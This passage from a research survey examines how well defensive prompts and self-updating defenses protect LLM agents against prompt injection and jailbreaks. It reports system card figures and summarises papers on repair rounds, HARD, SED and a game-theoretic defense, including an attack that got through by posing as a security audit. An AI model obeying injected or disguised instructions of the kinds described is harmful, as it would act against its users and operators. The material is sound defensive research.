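Real training hasn't gone that far. Ye and colleagues found that models still confuse roles, so an attacker can imitate a more trusted source. In nearly every scenario, Nasr and colleagues' search attack beat even Meta SecAlign, the Llama version trained to resist injections, though it typically needed more queries.

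Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to bring out with the right text. They estimated that β was about five times as large for a safety-trained Llama model as for the version without that training, but their estimates cover only two behaviors.

### Results from system cards

AI companies publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much the setting matters. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, with no additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking turned on, the results were much worse:

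| Computer use | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 17.8% | not given |
| At least one success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If the attempts were independent, the 78.6% would be close to 100%, so some scenarios must have resisted the attack much better than others. The two percentages in the bottom row match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the apparent benefit of the safeguards may come from only a few scenarios.

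The card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model had low failure rates against injections sent directly in chat and higher ones against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Both companies have since released newer models, including the two in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these results may not describe their current products.

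System cards also contain evidence that a fixed prompt can help a well-trained model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where its instructions include safety text, than through the developer interface without such instructions. The improvement appeared in both single messages and longer conversations. These results don't show how well the text would withstand an attacker who optimized against it.

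The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described weaknesses in some areas of child safety that remained after training. Anthropic largely dealt with them by updating the claude.ai prompt and said it was working to fix them through training in future models.

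## Revising the prompt and making attacks unprofitable

A developer can repair a prompt after it fails, and an attacker may give up when searching for a working attack costs more than a success would earn. The results so far have mostly kept the defense fixed and treated search as free. An October 2026 paper by Majumdar and Chavan drops each assumption in turn.

### Finding and repairing attacks in rounds

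Their developer works in rounds. In each round, testing or a real incident reveals some attacks that still work, and the developer changes the defense before the next round. The change can be to a prompt, a filter or the agent's permissions. Call an attack open if its success rate is still above a chosen threshold, and closed if not. The main theorem has three conditions:

- Each round has at least a chance ε of revealing any given open attack, whatever happened before.
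- Repairs work, so the developer closes every attack that a round reveals.
- Repairs last, so a closed attack never opens again.

A given attack then stays open through one round with a chance of at most 1 − ε, and through t rounds with a chance of at most (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over N possible attacks gives

chance that any attack is open after t rounds ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

The bound shrinks toward zero, so the developer eventually closes every attack, after at most N/ε rounds on average.

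Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and ε is 5%. After 100 rounds the bound is 5.9, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 1. After 200 rounds the bound is 3.5%, and after 225 it is just under 1%. With a million attacks and the same ε, the bound takes 360 rounds to fall below 1%.

ε can't stay the same as N rises, so this growth isn't as slow as it looks. If 1,000 attacks are open and each has a 5% chance of discovery, the first round must reveal 50 on average. A team that can test only k inputs per round therefore starts with an ε of at most k/N. Even if only 10^50 of the 10^100 possible 20-token strings were working attacks, a team testing a billion per round would have an ε of at most 10^−41, which is far too low to close the attacks on a prompt one at a time.

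Each repair therefore has to close a whole family of related attacks. Majumdar and Chavan extend the theorem to cover such repairs. Suppose each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random. Closing all of them one at a time takes about 7,485 rounds on average, but if they form ten equal families and each repair closes a family, it takes about 29. A family that testers rarely encounter can still stay open for a long time.

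### Why an edited prompt may lose old protection

One written rule in a prompt can block a whole family of attacks, but the repair may not last. When a programmer adds a pattern to a filter's block list, the old patterns still block whatever they blocked before. But every token of a prompt affects the model's response to every input, so a new sentence can undo protection that the old wording gave. In the earlier example, replacing prompt 1 with prompt 2 cuts attack 2's success rate from 0.9 to 0.2 but raises attack 1's from 0.1 to 0.8.

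Even occasional losses change the result completely. Suppose each round closes any given open attack with a chance of 5%, and the edit reopens any given closed one with a chance of 1%. In the long run, the share of attacks that are open settles at

0.01 / (0.05 + 0.01) = 1/6

With 1,000 attacks, about 167 are open at any time, however long the developer keeps working.

Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing collection of past attacks, along with some harmless requests. The developer accepts an update only if it blocks all the attacks and none of the harmless requests. They warn that passing one retest is not enough when the output is random. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a developer needs to see it fail 299 times in a row. For 1,000 stored attacks, that is 299,000 runs after every edit, or about $3,000 at one cent each. The check covers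 only the stored attacks, not unseen variants of them.

### When new attacks keep becoming possible

The theorem holds only if the number of possible attacks is finite. A limit on input length makes it finite, but developers move to models with longer inputs and give agents new tools, and both changes make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the developer still eventually blocks each attack, as long as repairs work and last, and each attack, once possible, has some minimum chance of being discovered in every round.

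Some attack may still be open at all times. If ten new attacks become possible every week and the developer closes each one three weeks later, 30 are always open, and an attacker needs only one.

The chance of discovery may also decline over time, for instance because a team tests less after launch, as long as it doesn't decline too fast. If the chances of finding a particular attack in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the team is certain to find it eventually. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the team never finds it. If nobody tests or revises a prompt after launch, the chance is zero in every later round, and attacks that worked at launch continue to work.

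### Defenses that rewrite themselves

Several research groups have used language models to repair defenses. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, a system that protects agents without changing the model's weights. HARD runs the agent on a set of attacks and collects the cases where the defense failed. A language model then decides how to fix each failure. It can send the failure to a second model that rewrites a security policy in the agent's prompt, or to a third that writes gate rules. Gate rules are patterns that ordinary code uses to block matching tool calls before they run.

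The researchers tested HARD on attacks it had not learned from, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. Four of the attacks were static. In the first adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly refined a single prompt. In the second, the attacker split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests over several turns. The second row of the table shows the best of three handwritten defenses for each attack.

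| Defense | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Poisoned memory | Poisoned skill | Adaptive: refined prompt | Adaptive: several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 20.5% | 63.9% | 60.5% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| Best handwritten | 36.1% | 19.2% | 36.5% | 39.5% | 30.1% | 24.1% |
| HARD, gate rules only | 53.0% | 19.2% | 30.8% | 45.7% | 32.5% | 26.5% |
| HARD, policy only | 16.9% | 1.3% | 32.7% | 12.3% | 27.7% | 4.8% |
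| HARD, both | 12.1% | 1.3% | 13.9% | 7.4% | 26.5% | 12.1% |

The paper's text gives slightly different static results for the combined version, averaged over four runs: 15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2%. Both sets of results are much better than those of the handwritten defenses.

HARD's advantage nearly disappears against the refined prompt. The rates of 26.5% and 30.1% correspond to 22 and 25 successes out of 83 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. Against the multi-turn attack, the policy alone did far better than any handwritten defense.

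HARD did not update again in response to either adaptive attack, so the attacker moved last. In the multi-turn attack, the attacker chose each request after seeing how the defended agent had handled the earlier ones. For the refined prompt, Ruan and colleagues don't say whether the attacker searched against HARD's final version or an earlier one. Either way, the search was probably weak, since it succeeded only 36.1% of the time against the undefended agent, while the static direct injections succeeded 66.3% of the time. These results therefore give little evidence of how HARD would do against a strong search aimed at its final policy.

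HARD's gate rules and its policy have opposite weaknesses. HARD automatically keeps every old gate rule, so the protection lasts, but the rules cover little beyond the attacks that prompted them. Over five rounds of multi-turn attacks, HARD wrote 97 gate rules. They lowered the attack success rate from 36.6% to 23.2% on the tasks it learned from, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on new ones. The policy covers new attacks better because the model merges and generalizes its rules. But the model rewrites the whole policy each time, so old protection can be lost. One rewritten policy made an exception for authorized security audits, and an attack presented as an audit got through.

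Rewriting can also make the agent worse at its ordinary work. When GPT-5.5 wrote the repairs for poisoned memories, the attack success rate fell to 20.3%, but the agent's score on users' own tasks during those attacks fell from 57.8% to 7.2%.

### Frozen and updating defenses compared

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a frozen defense with one that kept changing. In its system, SED, a judge model reviews each task after the agent finishes it. If the judge finds harm, SED writes a policy describing what to check for next time. For each new request, SED adds the few most relevant policies to the agent's prompt.

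The researchers ran an automated multi-turn attack called X-Teaming against GLM-5.2, an open model. Across all the harmful behaviors, the attack succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defense and 9.4% with SED. With SED's learning stopped after the first 100 behaviors, the rate was 13.4%. The frozen policies provided 10 points of the 14-percentage-point improvement, even though the attacker kept probing. The two versions of SED were identical for the first 100 behaviors, so these totals understate how much updating helped afterward.

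*CAITLYN* (2026) reports a harder test of a frozen version, in which the attacker could read the defense's rules. The attacker had up to five tries to rewrite each of 113 injections that the rules had blocked, and got 38 through. Another 50 could not get through because they had to contain text that the rules matched.

SED and HARD learn from successful attacks, so an attack may harm someone before the defense is repaired. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) presents a defense that learns from failed attacks instead. A small model rewrites each request before the main model sees it. When the main model refuses a request, the defense treats it as harmful and adjusts the small model to make similar refusals more likely. Against Llama 3, the PAIR attack succeeded 98% of the time with no defense, 61% with a frozen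 rewriting model and 31% with one that kept learning.

An attacker who sends many similar requests can pull this learning too far in one direction, so Kaneko and colleagues weaken updates that repeat recent ones. Without this step, the attack success rate was 10.9 points higher. They also retrain the small model on old examples so that it doesn't forget them, and leaving that out raised the rate by 1.1 points.

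In other systems, different parts do the learning. *EvoDefense* (2026) refines a defensive prompt using a store of past failures, while *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a separate filter that retrains itself when new kinds of jailbreak appear in a product's traffic. Any defense that learns from its inputs gives attackers a new way to influence it. *CAITLYN* warns that someone could submit fake attack samples to a shared system to make it block harmless requests.

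### Choosing a response at every turn

A defense can also react within a single conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu) models this as a game with many moves. At each turn, the defender, who is the game's leader, looks at the conversation so far and accepts, rejects or redirects the latest message, rather than choosing a text in advance. The attacker sees the response and chooses the next message.

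Both players reason backward from the end of the conversation. Let V(h) be 1 if the attacker can force a jailbreak after conversation h, and 0 if not. With b as the defender's response and a as the attacker's next message,

V(h) = min over b of max over a of V(h, b, a)

A developer who chooses a prompt gets only one minimum, taken before the conversation starts:

min over d of max over whole conversations of s(d, conversation)

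The turn-by-turn leader can fit each response to the attack in progress, while a single prompt has to work for every conversation. Looking ahead also changes which responses are good. Politely redirecting a dangerous role-play avoids immediate harm, but it keeps the role-play going and may give the attacker a chance to follow up. A leader who anticipates this may refuse right away.

However, Han and Zhu's payoffs are the same for a useful answer and a refusal, so a practical version would need a minimum level of benign utility to rule out refusing everything.

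Nobody can calculate V(h) for real conversations, so Han and Zhu built an approximation called the Purple Agent. It simulates messages that an attacker might send next and stores any that cause a jailbreak, along with real messages that have done so. It then blocks new messages that are very close in meaning to a stored one. It never deletes stored messages, so these repairs last.

Against Han and Zhu's stronger search on DeepSeek-V3, the Purple Agent cut the average number of jailbreaks from 46.4 to 17.7 in 100 rounds and from 79.0 to 39.4 in 200 rounds. With the defense, the second hundred rounds added about 22 jailbreaks despite the longer list, so there is no sign that the attacker was running out of options. On Llama-3.1-70B, the Purple Agent cut the number in 100 rounds only from 33.8 to 27.2. Han and Zhu did not test how often the Purple Agent blocks harmless messages.

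### When an attack costs more than it earns

Majumdar and Chavan next give effort a price. The defender commits to a level of protection, and the attacker sees it and decides how hard to search for a working attack. The defender is looking for the same weakness. If the defender finds it first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker profits until the defender repairs the damage. The model uses these quantities:

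- m is the rate at which the defender finds the weakness before an attack.
- μ is the rate at which the defender makes a repair after one, so a compromise lasts 1/μ on average.
- v is the value of a working attack to the attacker per unit of time.
- r is search productivity, so an attacker who puts in effort a finds the weakness at rate ra.
- c is the cost of each unit of effort.

The attacker's expected payoff is

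(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The fraction is the attacker's chance of winning the race. For very small amounts of effort, each unit raises that chance by r/m, and winning is worth v/μ, so a unit is worth vr/(mμ). Further effort is worth less. If even the first bit of effort isn't worth its cost, the attacker stays away. This happens when

mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c

Below that threshold, the attacker chooses the most profitable level of effort, and the chance of compromise is

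1 − √(mμ/θ)

Suppose a working attack earns the attacker 100 per day, r is 0.5, c is 10, and m and μ are both 1 per day. Then θ is 5 and the chance of compromise is 1 − √(1/5), or about 0.55. The table shows what happens when only m changes.

| Discovery rate m | Attacker's effort | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 86% |
| 1 | 2.47 | 55% |
| 2.5 | 2.07 | 29% |
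| 5 | 0 | 0% |

Better protection at first makes the attacker try harder, because the attacker now has to compete with the defender. A rise in attack attempts is therefore not evidence that a defense is getting worse.

As m approaches zero, the chance of compromise approaches 1 and the attacker needs hardly any effort. This limit is the closest the model comes to a prompt that nobody tests or revises, but applying it to a fixed prompt is an interpretation, since Majumdar and Chavan assume that the defender always makes some discoveries. They also assume that a weakness exists and give the attacker no penalty for taking longer. Without a competing defender, even a very slow search eventually succeeds in the model, but a real attacker might give up first.

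### Deterrence can cost too much

A developer who could deter attackers may still do better by accepting some risk. In the example, suppose each day of compromise costs the developer 100 and each unit added to m costs 12. Doing nothing leaves an expected loss of 55.3. Raising m from 1 to 5 deters the attacker and costs 48. The total is lowest, at 46.3, when the developer raises m to about 3.5, which costs 29.7 and leaves a one-in-six chance of compromise, with an expected loss of 16.7.

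Spending on repair can be worthwhile even when it doesn't make compromise less likely. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, a defender who could improve only discovery faced a 58% chance of compromise, which lasted 1 unit of time on average. A defender who could also speed up repair chose a plan with the same chance of compromise but less than half the average duration. Repair need not involve the prompt. A developer can cancel a stolen access token or switch off a tool while looking for better wording.

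### What delay is worth

A defensive prompt that eventually fails can still slow the attacker down. In the model, a prompt that makes the search k times slower divides r, and therefore θ, by k. Le and colleagues measured such a delay with AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack. Without a defense, the attack broke 98 of 100 behaviors, after a median of 3 iterations. With SED, it broke 10, and those took a median of 11.5 iterations.

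If a prompt slows the search by a factor of four, the chance of compromise in the example with m at 1 falls from 55% to 11%, and a factor of five would deter the attacker completely. With m at 0.01, a factor of four lowers the chance only from 96% to 91%, and deterrence would require a factor of 500. Delay helps very little unless someone uses the time to find and repair the weakness, so the prompts that lasted for hundreds of rounds in Deep and colleagues' tests would be much more useful to a developer who was watching.

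### Attackers who make mistakes

So far the attacker has always chosen the most profitable option. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, study attackers who choose better options more often but not always. They use a standard formula called quantal response:

chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(λ × its payoff to the attacker)

When λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, the attacker gets closer to always choosing the best option.

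The researchers applied this to decoys on computer networks, so applying it to prompts is an interpretation. In the earlier example where attack 2 takes effort worth 0.85, a perfect attacker facing prompt 1 only narrowly prefers attack 1. The table shows how often attacks succeed when the attacker follows the formula instead.

| λ | Attack success rate, prompt 1 | Attack success rate, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
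| 0 (random) | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 50 | 16% | 80% |
| Perfect attacker | 10% | 80% |

Prompt 1 is still the better choice unless the attacker picks at random, but a developer who expected 10% of attacks to succeed could see 40% succeed.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem on their networks. The best plan against a perfect attacker often left several targets equally attractive, and the standard calculation broke these ties in the defender's favor. An attacker who acts with any randomness spreads attacks across all of them. In one 16-computer network, this lowered the defender's result to roughly −80, from an expected −63.

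Plans designed for an imperfect attacker beat the standard plan in all 144 comparisons, even when the assumed λ was wrong. They lost narrowly to attackers who nearly always picked the best target. In a smaller network, a moderately confused attacker did the most damage, even though the defender had planned for exactly that attacker.

### Casual attackers and falling costs

Many attackers copy a few attacks from the internet, try them and give up without searching for new ones. Results against static attacks are a fair guide to how well a defensive prompt will hold up against these people, and many defensive prompts do well in such tests.

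Suppose 1,000 people attack a chatbot, 950 of them casually. A defensive prompt cuts the casual attackers' success rate from 60% to 15%, but the other 50 search until they find something that works. The prompt then lowers the number of successful attackers from 620 to about 190. This prevents more than two-thirds of the harm if each success produces one embarrassing answer, but almost none if a single success exposes the customer database.

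The benefit lasts only until one of the 50 publishes a working attack. A developer may then be able to block that attack by revising the prompt, but a fixed prompt remains vulnerable to it.

Attacks are also getting cheaper as language models take over the search. Majumdar and Chavan calculated how a defender should respond as the cost of effort falls. Their other values are illustrative. They set v = 4, r = 1 and the defender's loss to 8 per unit of time. The rates m and μ both start at 1, and each added unit costs 0.6 for m and 1.2 for μ.

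| Attacker's cost of effort c | Best m | Best μ | Chance of compromise | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0% | 2.58 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 3.71 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 2.40 | 73% | 4.10 |

When attacks are expensive, the defender does not need to act. As they get cheaper, the defender first invests in deterrence, then abandons it and concentrates on quick repair.

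The same models can make testing cheaper for the defender. If the repair rate stays fixed, and L is the defender's loss per unit of time and κ the cost of adding one unit to m, deterrence is worth buying when

κ ≤ Lc/(2vr)

If c and κ both fall to a tenth of their old values, this condition doesn't change, because the defender needs ten times the discovery rate but each unit costs a tenth as much. A developer who leaves the prompt alone is affected only by the fall in c, which raises the chance of compromise from 55% to 86% in the example with m and μ at 1. Using the same prompt and model in ten products has the same effect as that fall if one attack works on all of them, because v is then ten times as large.
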